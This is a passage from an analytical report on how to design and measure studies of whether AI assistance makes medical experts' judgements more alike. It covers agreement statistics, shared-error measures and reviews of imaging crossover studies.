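An unselected set would need 800 cases to yield 120 on which the AI is wrong. Researchers can instead run the AI on a large archive, compare its output with the reference standard, and choose a fixed number of cases it got wrong before any expert reads them. The FDA advises against selecting cases by the software's performance, which is sensible for a study estimating how much a product helps in ordinary use, because a set full of the AI's mistakes would make the product look worse than it is. A study of homogenisation can avoid that bias by reporting the cases the AI got right and wrong separately, and by weighting them by their ordinary frequencies in any overall figure.

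Weighting can't correct a change in the readers' behaviour, though. If the AI were wrong on half of the cases, the readers would soon notice and stop trusting it. Dividing the cases among groups of readers, as the prostate study did, can avoid this. Four groups could each read a different set of 200 cases, with the AI wrong on exactly 30 of them. The study would still have its 120 AI-wrong cases, and no reader would see an unusual share of mistakes.

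The reference standard also has to be better here than in an ordinary accuracy study. Suppose it is wrong on 3% of cases, independently of the AI. In a set of 200, the AI would then appear to be wrong on about 34 cases but would actually be right on five of them. Experts who agreed with the AI on those five would look over-reliant even though they were correct. An expert consensus could easily be wrong that often, so biopsy or long follow-up is preferable where it exists.

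### Arms that separate the explanations

Some explanations remain hard to tell apart even with a good set of cases. Adding arms (further conditions in which the experts judge the cases) can help to separate them.

One such arm is a second unaided reading. In the prostate study, the aided and unaided scores differed in 1,195 of the 3,660 pairs, and 608 of these changes switched a man's result between negative and positive. Some of the changes were surely due to the AI, because accuracy improved. But the readers never read the same scan unaided twice, so we don't know how many scores would have changed without the AI.

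If experts repeat some of their readings, both with and without AI, researchers can separate scatter (the variation in one expert's scores for the same case) from lasting differences between experts. Suppose two radiologists score suspicion from 0 to 100. Without AI, the squared difference between their scores for the same case averages 50, and the squared difference between one radiologist's two scores for the same case averages 30. Scatter accounts for 30 of the 50, which leaves 20 for lasting differences. Now suppose that with AI the average between the radiologists falls to 30. If the average within each radiologist falls to 10, lasting differences still account for 20 and only scatter has shrunk. If it stays at 30, the lasting differences have disappeared. A fall in scatter is reassuring only if shared errors have not risen on cases the AI gets wrong.

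In another arm, each expert would get advice from a different AI. This would show whether the harm comes from sharing an AI or from taking advice at all. The AIs should be about equally accurate, and the researchers need to know how often they fail on the same cases, since different products may have similar weaknesses. With six readers and three AIs, the researchers could rotate the AIs so that each one assists two readers on every case. Some pairs of readers would then share an AI and others would not, while the case and the average quality of the advice stayed the same.

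In the earlier model, where readers adopt the AI's answer half the time, two readers who share an AI both err on 36% of the cases it gets wrong. If the second reader uses a different AI with unrelated mistakes, they both err on 10.5% of those cases. Over all cases, the gap is only about 3 percentage points, which a study of 200 cases would probably fail to detect.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that models like the one in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* show how different algorithms might do better than a shared one, but do not establish that they will in practice. A limited search of preprints found no study in which each expert had a different AI, although the medical literature may contain one. The closest experiment found was *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), in which each participant saw the predictions of several AIs at once. With three AIs, participants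 usually became more accurate after the advice, even when the AIs disagreed. When five AIs were almost evenly split, accuracy did not change significantly. The experiment examined how people handle conflicting advice, but not whether two people make fewer shared mistakes when each consults a different AI.

A further arm would replace the AI with a human adviser of similar accuracy. All of the experts would see the same colleague's marks and score, in the same format as the AI's. Breast screening already has something like this where the second reader can look up the first reader's opinion. If the colleague's advice increases shared errors as much as the AI's does, the effect comes from shared advice in general. The concern is specific to AI if the AI increases them more, perhaps because people defer to it more readily.

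The panels being compared must also be the same size. In the same model, sharing an AI lowers the accuracy of a three-reader majority vote by 1.7 percentage points. Comparing three aided readers with five unaided ones would make the loss look almost four times as large. The fairest method is to form every possible panel of three from the same readers and score each panel with and without the AI. Eight readers yield 56 such panels, but the results are not independent because the panels share readers.

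### From results to conclusions

The table assumes enough AI-wrong cases to measure shared errors reasonably well. More than one row can apply to the same study.

| What happens with the AI | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| Agreement and accuracy rise, and shared errors on AI-wrong cases do not | The experts converged on the truth |
| Experts agree more with themselves, lasting differences between them stay the same, and shared errors on AI-wrong cases do not rise | Random scatter fell |
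| Shared errors on AI-wrong cases rise, but much less when each expert has a different AI | Homogenisation through a shared source |
| Shared errors rise as much with different AIs as with a shared one | The AIs have the same blind spots, or using any AI changes how experts judge |
| Shared errors rise as much with shared human advice | Shared advice causes the effect, whether or not it comes from an AI |
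| Overall agreement is unchanged, but shared errors rise on AI-wrong cases and fall on the others | Reliance on the AI's mistakes, which the total conceals |
| Individuals become more accurate, but panels of the same size become less accurate | Lost independence outweighs the individual gains |
| Unaided readings grow more alike after the experts have used the AI | Carry-over, so the crossover understates homogenisation |
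| Shared errors show no clear change, and the confidence interval is wide | No conclusion either way |

A study with all of these arms would be a lot of work. Four groups of six readers, each judging 200 cases twice unaided, once with rotating AIs and once with a colleague's advice, would produce 19,200 readings, compared with 7,320 in the prostate study. The three washouts would take at least twelve weeks. Reanalysing existing crossovers would be less work as a first step. In the prostate study, at least eight people read each scan with and without the AI, so those readings could show how often they erred together on the scans the AI got wrong.

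## Measuring agreement and shared errors

Researchers who reanalyse a crossover study to look for homogenisation usually calculate agreement. They can measure it in several ways, and different measures can lead to opposite conclusions from the same readings.

### Yes-or-no answers

AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a handbook chapter, has an invented example in which two raters sort 100 cases into two categories. If the raters are radiologists deciding which mammograms to flag, the counts are:

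| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| A does not flag | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They give the same answer on 35 + 40 of the 100 cases, so their percentage agreement is 75%. Some of that would happen even if neither reader's answers had anything to do with the other's. A flags 55% of cases and B flags 40%, so by chance they would both flag 22% (0.55 × 0.40) and both clear 27% (0.45 × 0.60), which makes 49%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining 51% that they achieved:

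κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.51

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

Two alternatives to kappa use the same formula with a different pₑ. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) always uses a pₑ of 0.5 for a yes-or-no question, so it reduces to 2pₒ − 1. Gwet's agreement coefficient (AC1) uses a pₑ of 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases the two readers flag. Both measures are 0.50 in the example, almost the same as kappa, because the readers flag about half of the cases.

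Percent agreement and kappa diverge when a finding is rare. Suppose two readers are each right on 90% of cases, whether or not the patient has the disease, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 82% of cases however common the disease is. If half of the patients have it, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If 1% have it, each reader flags about 11% of patients, most of them healthy. Chance agreement is then 81%, and kappa drops to 0.07, although the readers are as accurate as before. Kappa also drops when a finding is very common. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa for evaluators of fixed accuracy and finds that the problem becomes evident once a finding is present in more than 60% of cases.

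Quinn and colleagues compared the measures on their English screening records. The programme recalled 7.5% of women at their first screen, when readers had no earlier images to consult, and 3.0% at later screens.

| Measure | Invented example | First screens | Later screens | Later screens, cancer | Later screens, no cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 75% | 93.6% | 97.2% | 90.2% | 97.4% |
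| Cohen's kappa | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| PABAK | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

By every measure except kappa, the readers agreed less at first screens than at later ones, and less about women with cancer than about women without it. Kappa was the same for first and later screens and much higher for women with cancer. Quinn and colleagues attribute this to how rarely readers recall women without cancer. They conclude that kappa is inappropriate for screening and for comparing any groups in which the finding is not equally common.

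They are right to distrust such comparisons, but percentage agreement also depends on how often readers recall women. By the paper's counts, both readers recalled 48% of the women whom at least one reader recalled at first screens, and 46% at later screens. The overlap in whom they recalled was therefore about the same. Percentage agreement was higher at later screens mainly because there were proportionally more women whom neither reader recalled.

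Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, defend kappa more directly. They point out that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two independent readers who say yes equally often would disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. In their example, two readers each say yes to 90 of 100 cases and never say no to the same case. They agree on 80% of cases, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

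I think the case for kappa is slightly stronger when the question is whether AI makes experts more alike. Suppose two readers each flag 10% of patients, and half the patients each reader flags are also flagged by the other. With AI, each reader flags only 6%, and half are still shared. Percentage agreement rises from 90% to 94% and PABAK from 0.80 to 0.88, only because the readers flag fewer patients. Kappa barely changes, from 0.44 to 0.47. This could easily matter in practice, since the readers in the Swedish mammography study recalled less than half as many healthy women when they had the AI. The safest course is to publish the four counts (patients flagged by both readers, only the first, only the second, and neither), with and without AI, and separately for patients with and without the disease.

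### More readers and finer scales

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more readers. For each case, researchers calculate the share of pairs of readers who agree. If r readers judge the case and r₁ of them flag it while r₂ do not, that share is

[r₁(r₁ − 1) + r₂(r₂ − 1)] / [r(r − 1)]

When two of three readers flag a case, one of the three pairs of readers agrees. The average share of agreeing pairs across all cases is pₒ, and pₑ is found by squaring each answer's overall share and adding the results. Adding readers doesn't solve the problem with rare findings, which *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes as common to all kappa-type measures.

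Many experts give a grade and not a yes or no. Vanbelle (2017), in *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data*, writes every two-reader kappa in a form that covers both:

κ = 1 − (average disagreement observed) / (average disagreement if the answers were unrelated)

In unweighted Cohen's kappa, every disagreement counts as 1. In linear weighted kappa, a disagreement counts as the number of steps between the two grades, and in quadratic weighted kappa as the square of that number. If one expert gives a grade of 2 and another gives a 5, the disagreement counts as 1, 3 or 9 respectively. If an AI turned wide disagreements into one-step disagreements, weighted kappa would rise a good deal, but unweighted kappa might not.

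With large samples, quadratic weighted kappa is equivalent to an intraclass correlation (ICC), the usual measure for numerical scores. When the same readers score every case, the ICC for a single reader is

ICC = V(cases) / [V(cases) + V(readers) + V(rest)]

where V(cases) is the variance that comes from real differences between cases, V(readers) comes from some readers scoring higher than others overall, and V(rest) is everything else. If these are 80, 10 and 10, the ICC is 0.80. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, stress that an ICC is impossible to interpret unless researchers report which version they used. If only the ranking of cases matters, they can leave out V(readers), which gives 0.89 here. If they want the reliability of three readers' average score, it is 0.92.

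The ICC also depends on how much the scores vary between cases. Suppose an AI encourages readers to use more of the scale, so that V(cases) doubles to 160 while the readers differ from one another as much as before. The ICC then rises from 0.80 to 0.89.

Limits of agreement, the range expected to contain 95% of the differences between two readings, avoid this because they are in the units of the score. In the earlier example of two radiologists scoring suspicion from 0 to 100, the average squared difference fell from 50 to 30 with AI, so the limits would narrow from about ±14 points to ±11. *Three-way Mixed Effect ANOVA to Estimate MRMC Limits of Agreement* (Wen and Gallas, 2021) shows how to calculate limits for studies in which many readers score the same cases under two conditions. Its model assumes that scores vary equally in both conditions, so researchers looking for homogenisation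 would have to estimate the variation separately with and without AI.

That model includes a term for how much a change of condition shifts every reader's score on a particular case. Subtracting one reader's score from another's in the same condition cancels this term, so limits of agreement between readers cannot detect an AI that shifts all their scores on a case by the same amount.

### Testing a change in kappa

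When researchers judge whether a rise in kappa like the one in the hip-fracture study could be due to chance, they need to account for the same clinicians having assessed the same images with and without AI. Clinicians who disagree about a case without AI will often disagree about it with AI too, so the two kappas tend to be correlated.

Vanbelle handles this with a bootstrap, which means drawing many new samples from the study's own data and seeing how much the result varies. Her version redraws the cases but keeps the observers fixed, so its conclusions apply only to those observers. To generalise to other experts, researchers have to redraw both. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) does this for any data arranged in rows and columns, and for a crossover study the steps would be:

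1. Draw as many readers as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the cases in the same way, independently of the readers.
3. For every reader and case drawn, take both the aided and the unaided reading.
4. Calculate kappa with AI and without it, and subtract.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is an approximate confidence interval.

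Researchers who resample readers with replacement have to exclude pairs that match a reader with herself, because those pairs always agree perfectly. With six readers, about one pair in six is of this kind. If some patients contribute several images, researchers should resample patients rather than individual images, because images of the same patient tend to be similar.

The interval is only approximate. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites a proof by McCullagh that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance when readers and cases both vary in this way. Francq, Boachie and Vidmar, in *A paradox when comparing two correlated agreement coefficients*, add that the bootstrap can give biased intervals because agreement coefficients have a maximum.

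Small studies have little chance of detecting a change in agreement. In Vanbelle's example, two medical students rated 40 swallowing images from 20 patients, then rated them again two weeks later. On one feature, the kappa between first and second ratings was 0.54 for one student and 0.75 for the other when they worked separately, and 0.90 when they worked together. Even differences this large were compatible with chance (p = 0.13).

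### Agreement with each other and with the truth

Papers use "agreement" both when two experts give the same answer and when an expert's answer matches the reference standard. Vanbelle applies kappa to both. Geijer and colleagues reserve "validity" for comparisons with an outside criterion. This distinction is useful because a kappa of 0.6 between a radiologist and biopsy results measures her accuracy, but two radiologists can reach the same kappa with each other while both are wrong quite often.

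If half of the patients have the disease, readers err equally often on patients with and without it, and their errors are independent, then the kappa between two readers is the product of their kappas with the truth. Two readers who each have a kappa of 0.6 against biopsy should then have a kappa of 0.36 with each other, and a higher value means that they make the same errors more often than they would by chance.

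More generally, two readers answering a yes-or-no question disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. It follows that

agreement = 1 − Pr(A wrong) − Pr(B wrong) + 2 × Pr(both wrong)

Accurate experts must agree on most cases. Two readers who are each right on 95% of cases must agree on at least 90%, while two who are each right on 80% could agree on as few as 60%. But readers who are each right on 80% will also agree on 90% if they are wrong together on 15% of cases. Reporting only 90% agreement therefore doesn't distinguish accurate readers from less accurate readers who share many errors.

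### Measures of shared error

With a reference standard, researchers can count the cases on which both experts are wrong and compare the result with what independence would produce:

excess joint error = Pr(both wrong) − Pr(A wrong) × Pr(B wrong)

Error correlation puts this on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that the experts err on exactly the same cases:

error correlation = excess joint error / √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

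where a and b are the two experts' error rates. Engineers used the same comparison in the 1980s. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, recount an experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each went through a million tests. The versions failed together substantially more often than independence predicted, as one would expect if some inputs are harder than others.

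Quinn and colleagues' paper gives the counts needed to calculate these measures for screening without AI. An error is either failing to recall a woman with cancer or recalling a woman without it.

| | Both readers wrong | Expected if independent | Ratio | Excess joint error | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 42.7% | 22.7% | 1.9 | 20.0 points | 0.80 |
| Women without cancer | 2.4% | 0.17% | 14 | 2.2 points | 0.56 |

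By the ratio, the readers share false alarms far more than missed cancers, but by the other two measures they share missed cancers more. The measures disagree because all three depend on the readers' accuracy. Each reader failed to recall nearly half of the women with cancer, and two readers with error rates that high cannot err together much more than twice as often as independent readers would. For false alarms, which were much rarer, the ratio could have reached 23. Excess joint error, in contrast, must be small when errors are rare, because it cannot exceed the smaller of the two readers' error rates.

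Error correlation only partly corrects for this, because it can reach 1 only if both experts have the same error rate. If one expert is wrong on 5% of cases and the other on 20%, the correlation cannot exceed 0.46.

Error correlation can also rise without anyone copying a mistake. The readers in the earlier example were right on 90% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, and hard cases made up a fifth of the total. Their error correlation was 0.25. If an AI helped them get every easy case right but made no difference to the hard ones, they would be wrong together on 7.2% of cases instead of 8%. Their error correlation would nevertheless rise to 0.55, because all their remaining errors would be on hard cases. Excess joint error would also rise, from 4 to 5.8 percentage points.

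Joint error on cases the AI got wrong is a more direct test. In this example it would not change, because the AI did not change the experts' answers on those cases. But joint error still depends on accuracy, since experts who find those cases hard will often err together without AI. Only the change with AI is therefore informative. When a question has more than two possible answers, researchers should also record whether the experts gave the same wrong answer, since two experts can both be wrong and still disagree.

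### An audit of paired errors

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how often a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, makes the same errors as their clinicians before adopting it for second opinions on diagnoses. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both sets of answers against a reference standard set in advance. Each case falls into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong. Two models can each be 90% accurate, yet one may fail on the same cases as the clinicians while the other could catch their mistakes.

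Amoei and colleagues give a worked example with 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong on 8.0% of them, only the model on 6.0%, and both on 1.5%. The overall error rates are therefore 9.5% and 7.5%, and if errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases. The observed 1.5% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.5%) is 2.1 times that rate. They suggest, as an example, that a hospital might reject a model if its rate of shared errors with clinicians is more than 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors, with a stricter limit for cases where an error could do serious harm.

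That threshold looks too strict. The error correlation in the example is only about 0.10, and the model is right on 84% of the cases that the clinician gets wrong, compared with 92.5% if their errors were independent. A hospital could reasonably want such a model. The test also needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass it in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

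The audit compares a clinician with a model, so it does not show whether two clinicians' judgements become more alike. To measure that, a hospital would have to sort cases into the same four groups for pairs of clinicians, with and without the model. Amoei and colleagues call for repeating the audit with clinicians using the model, because the offline version can show only which errors the model might correct. A model whose mistakes differ from the clinicians' is most useful as a separate opinion, but it can also do the most harm if they defer to it, because its mistakes fall on cases they would have got right. Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit of this kind from a hospital's own cases.

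### What the measures show in the three-reader model

The earlier model of three readers who adopt a shared AI's answer half the time shows how the measures behave when the cause is known. The kappa values are calculated for a set in which half of the cases are positive and errors are equally common on positive and negative cases.

| | Without AI | With a shared AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | 80% | 82.5% |
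| Agreement between two readers | 68% | 77.5% |
| Kappa between two readers | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Both wrong, all cases | 4% | 6.25% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.22 |
| Agreement on AI-wrong cases | 68% | 52% |
| Both wrong on AI-wrong cases | 4% | 36% |

If the readers had reached 82.5% accuracy with independent errors, they would have agreed on 71.1% of cases, and kappa would have been 0.42. Higher accuracy therefore explains about 3 of the 9.5 points by which agreement rose. The other 6.4 points are homogenisation, which is twice the excess joint error of 3.2 points, as the formula for agreement requires. A study that reported only accuracy and kappa would show both improving.

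On AI-wrong cases, agreement falls from 68% to 52% because relying on the AI lowers each reader's accuracy from 80% to 40%. The fall is not evidence that readers resisted the AI and judged for themselves. Two readers agree least when each is right about half the time, and more often when both are usually right or both usually wrong. As reliance grows, agreement therefore falls at first, reaching a low of 50% when readers adopt the AI's answer 37.5% of the time, and then rises. If they adopted it 90% of the time, they would agree on 85% of AI-wrong cases, nearly always on the wrong answer.

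Low agreement on AI-wrong cases is therefore not evidence of independence, and neither is a low error correlation within those cases. In the model, that correlation is zero because each reader decides separately whether to follow the AI. Both readers are wrong on 36% of these cases, which is the rate expected by chance when each has an error rate of 60%. The shared influence is visible only when that 36% is compared with the 4% of the same cases that both readers got wrong without the AI.

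## What crossover studies in medical imaging found

In many imaging studies, doctors have read the same cases with and without AI, but few of these studies both balanced the reading order and measured how far the readers agreed with one another. The largest balanced crossover in this report, on prostate cancer, reports only accuracy. The studies that give a kappa between readers mostly had everyone read without AI first, then with it. Researchers already knew that reading order or recall could bias results, and *Added Value of Deep Learning-based Detection System for Multiple Major Findings* (2021) used a randomised crossover for chest X-rays because earlier work might have been biased in this way.

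Besides the prostate and hip-fracture studies, four others are worth comparing. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had radiologists grade breast tissue (*Quantitative Glandular Tissue Component Assessment on Breast Ultrasound*). Lei, Gaya and colleagues (2025) had clinicians judge how clean the bowel was in videos from a swallowed camera (*Inter- and Intraobserver Variability in Bowel Preparation Scoring for Colon Capsule Endoscopy*). Ahmadzade and colleagues tested radiologists on mammograms. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports a 2026 study from Munich.

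In the table, arrows point from the result without AI to the result with AI, and a dash means the source gives no figure.

| Study | Readers and cases | Balanced order? | Washout | Agreement between readers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, Twilt and colleagues | 61 readers, 360 men | Yes | 4 weeks | None in the article | AUROC 0.882 → 0.916 |
| Chest X-ray, EMJ | 5 readers, 1,200 patients | Described as a crossover | 14 days | – | No overall gain |
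| Mammography, Ahmadzade and colleagues | 14 readers, 65 women | Described as a crossover | – | – | Kappa with the gold standard for breast density, general radiologists: 0.50 → 0.81 |
| Hip fracture, *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* | 5 readers, 82 X-rays | No, AI always second | 4 weeks | Fleiss's kappa 0.49 → 0.61 | 79% → 85% of readings correct |
| Breast ultrasound, Jiang and colleagues | 4 readers, 150 women | No, AI always second | 4 weeks | Fleiss's kappa 0.36 → 0.59 | 64% → 79% of readings correct |
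| Capsule endoscopy, Lei and colleagues | 9 readers, then 8, 25 videos | No, AI always second | 8–24 weeks | Fleiss's kappa 0.27 → 0.27, ICC 0.90 → 0.69 | No independent reference standard |

AUROC is the chance that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Hip fractures: a rise that accuracy can explain

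*Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* reports how many of the 26 X-rays with a fracture, and how many of the 56 without one, each of the five readers judged correctly. These counts are enough to estimate how often the readers would have agreed if their errors had been independent, and to compare that with how often they did agree.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
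| Agreement expected from accuracy alone | 67% | 75% |
| Actual agreement, worked back from kappa | 76% | 82% |
| Kappa expected from accuracy alone | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Actual kappa | 0.49 | 0.61 |

In both sessions, the readers agreed more than independent readers would have, presumably because some X-rays were hard for everyone. But the excess fell from about 9 percentage points to 7. The gain in accuracy would by itself have raised kappa by 0.16, but kappa rose by only 0.12. So the overall figures show no homogenisation, and the gain in accuracy could account for the whole rise in agreement.

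This is a rough estimate from a small study. Some of the paper's percentages don't quite match its counts, but the differences are too small to affect the overall result. The fixed order of the sessions is a bigger problem. The researchers put the AI session second so that the AI could not influence the unaided readings, but this means that any benefit from practice counts as a benefit of the AI.

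The calculation also doesn't measure agreement on the cases that matter most, the 10 of 82 X-rays that the AI got wrong. It missed five fractures and raised five false alarms. The paper does not report how often the readers agreed, or were wrong together, on those ten X-rays, and ten would be too few to support a conclusion anyway.

The paper describes the AI's errors and the readers' errors as complementary, which would make the AI a useful second opinion, but the errors in its examples are similar. The AI mistook normal growth plates for fractures, and the unaided readers similarly misread normal features of a growing hip. Both also missed subtle fractures in which the bone had barely moved. If the same images mislead both the AI and the doctors, the AI's advice may confirm a mistake the doctors were already inclined to make.

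### Breast ultrasound: fewer new mistakes than the kappa can show

Jiang and colleagues asked two senior and two junior radiologists to sort ultrasound images into four grades, based on the percentage of the breast's fibrous and glandular tissue that was glandular. In the second session, the radiologists saw the AI's estimate of that percentage and its suggested grade, which they could accept or change. Agreement between the radiologists rose considerably, as did each one's accuracy.

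Again, higher accuracy could explain most or all of the rise in agreement. If the readers' errors were independent, their higher accuracy would have raised their agreement by 13 to 22 percentage points, depending on how often two mistaken readers choose the same wrong grade. The published kappas correspond to a rise of about 18 points, assuming the readers used the four grades about equally.

Jiang and colleagues also report how many of each reader's answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, which most studies leave out.

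| Reader | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior 1 | 22 | 2 | 133 of 150 |
| Senior 2 | 20 | 3 | 131 of 150 |
| Junior 1 | 33 | 7 | 114 of 150 |
| Junior 2 | 37 | 9 | 96 of 150 |

A case can become a shared mistake, with both readers wrong, only if at least one of them goes from right to wrong. The two seniors did that five times between them, so they can have gained at most five shared mistakes in 150 cases. The two juniors can have gained at most 16. These counts exclude any cases in which two readers who had been wrong in different ways settled on the same wrong grade.

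The AI itself graded 117 of the 150 images correctly. The first senior was right on 133, so she must have been right on at least 16 of the 33 that the AI got wrong. The second senior must have been right on at least 14 of them, so neither was simply accepting the AI's grades. The juniors scored below the AI, so the same calculation gives no minimum for them. They might have often changed its correct grades to wrong ones, or they might have accepted most of its wrong grades.

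Most of those errors were on the 36 images with the most glandular tissue. The AI graded 26 of them too low, 25 by one grade. Such consistent errors could easily pull several readers the same way, so these images would have been a good place to look for homogenisation, but Jiang and colleagues do not report how far the readers agreed on them.

The reference standard was also not fully independent of AI. Another AI model drew the first outlines of the tissue, then a senior radiologist corrected them and a second one checked the result. If some of that model's biases remained after these corrections, the assisting AI could look more accurate than it was, and so could readers who agreed with it. Jiang and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effect of the AI from those of reading order and repeated reading.

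### Capsule endoscopy: no consistent gain

Lei and colleagues found no general rise in agreement. Their readers scored three segments of the bowel from 0 to 3 according to how much of the wall was visible. With AI, Fleiss's kappa stayed at 0.27 and the ICC fell from 0.90 to 0.69. Kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.41 among experienced readers but fell from 0.24 to 0.15 among less experienced readers.

The paper also gives bootstrapped versions of these figures, which look worse. With AI, kappa is 0.14 for all readers, and for experienced readers it falls slightly, from 0.29 to 0.27. These figures are hard to interpret because the interval printed beside the 0.14 runs from 0.10 to 0.11, which excludes the estimate itself. The safest reading is that agreement did not improve overall and that the apparent gain among experienced readers is too uncertain to rely on.

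The AI's advice was also only part of what changed between the two sessions, because the second used a shorter and different way of reading. In the first session the readers watched whole videos. In the second they saw a timeline of cleanliness and the six frames from each segment that the AI had picked as the dirtiest, and could look at a few neighbouring frames. Scores fell by 1.46 points on average, which isn't surprising when readers see mostly the dirtiest parts of the bowel. The camera may also turn as it travels, so a patch of wall that is hidden in a dirty frame may be clear a moment later.

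Lei and colleagues suggest that the less experienced readers relied too heavily on the timeline, while the experienced ones looked more closely at the images. This explanation doesn't fit very well, because readers who copy the same source should agree more, not less. Perhaps the less experienced readers did rely on the timeline but interpreted it differently from one another, since it did not specify which score to give.

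AI may make experts' judgements more alike when its output takes the same form as the judgement they have to give. Agreement rose with the ultrasound system, which gave each reader the grade she had to enter, but not with the capsule system, whose output still needed interpreting. Twilt and colleagues make a related point about prostate scans. Their AI's score from 1 to 10 did not match the radiologists' five-point scale and did not reduce the number of uncertain verdicts, whereas AI scores that resembled the radiologists' scale had done so in earlier studies. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways, but a crossover study could test it by presenting one AI's output in two formats.

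The capsule study also cannot show whether readers shared mistakes, because it had no independent answer to check them against. It does suggest that people who work together may share reading habits, whether or not they use the same AI. Lei and colleagues recalculated agreement leaving out one reader at a time, and in the AI session it changed noticeably when any one of four readers was left out. These four came from two centres, each with a nurse and a consultant who were used to working together.

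### Prostate MRI and mammography

The prostate study by Twilt and colleagues comes closest to the design needed to test whether AI makes readers' judgements more alike, but they compare each reader's readings with AI only with the same reader's readings without it.

The AI clearly influenced the readers. Compared with their unaided readings, they gave more low scores when the AI's score was low, more high scores when it was high, and more scores in the middle category when it was in the middle. For scans that the AI scored 6, the share of readings in the middle category rose from 24% to 29%. At least one reader's verdict changed between negative and positive on 246 of the 360 scans, and on some scans as many as seven readers changed theirs.

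Eight to eleven people read each scan, so seven changes means that most readers changed their scores. This was useful correction if the AI was right about those scans, but would be a striking case of shared error if it was wrong. The article doesn't report whether the readers changed in the same direction or whether they ended up right. To find out, researchers would also have to decide what counts as a wrong score, since 5 out of 10 is neither a yes nor a no.

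The AI alone had an AUROC of 0.947, higher than the readers achieved with its help. The average reader would therefore have been more accurate by following it more closely, but would also have shared more of its mistakes.

Ahmadzade and colleagues set out to study agreement directly, with 14 general and specialist breast radiologists. They report that kappa rose from 0.50 to 0.81 with AI when general radiologists judged breast density, but this kappa compares the radiologists with a gold standard, so it measures accuracy rather than agreement between radiologists. They also conclude that AI reduced variation across levels of experience and made individual radiologists more consistent with themselves, but copying the AI could have had the same effects.

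Breast density is an awkward test because no biopsy can determine how dense a breast looks, so the gold standard has to be a person's judgement or a program's measurement. If that standard resembles the way the AI measures density, it is hard to distinguish agreeing with the AI from being right.

### Two studies that were not crossovers in this sense

Kurmukov, Chernina and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Deep Learning Aid on the Workload and Interpretation Accuracy*, call their study a crossover, but no radiologist read the same chest CT scan twice. Twenty radiologists each read 10 scans with AI and 10 different ones without it. Each scan had one aided reader and one unaided reader from this group, so the design allows a comparison of accuracy but not a calculation of agreement between two aided readers.

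The study still gives reason for caution about unaided readings. A control group of ten radiologists, who knew nothing about the AI, found 42% of the abnormalities on average. A second group of ten, who had only been told what kinds of abnormality the AI looks for, found 54%. The radiologists who used the AI for half of their scans found 63% on the other half, which they read without it. The groups were made up of different people, so differences in skill may explain some of the gap. But it seems that just knowing what the AI detects can change what a doctor looks for, in which case a crossover would understate the AI's effect.

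With AI, the same radiologists found 92% of the abnormalities, close to the 90% that the AI found alone. Their report form already contained the AI's findings when they opened it, so they had to delete any finding they disagreed with. All the authors worked for the company that makes the software.

*Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* describes a contest in which 111 radiologists read 50 X-rays without AI and then 50 different ones with it. Their average score rose from 597 to 619, and the time they took fell by about two fifths. The AI may explain only part of the improvement, because the second set might have been easier or the radiologists might have got used to the task.

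### The 140-radiologist study

A much larger experiment found hardly any benefit on average. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks, such as judging whether the heart was enlarged. The radiologists gave probabilities from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far each one was from the reference standard. AI reduced the average error by 0.05 points, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.29, according to the paper's supplement.

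The effect varied widely around that average. When readers judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the estimated effect ranged from an 8.9-point increase in a reader's error to a 5.6-point decrease. Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit.

The experiment combined several designs rather than using a single crossover. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger dataset from an overlapping team, with 227 radiologists and 324 cases. It includes some designs that compare a radiologist with herself and others that compare different radiologists.

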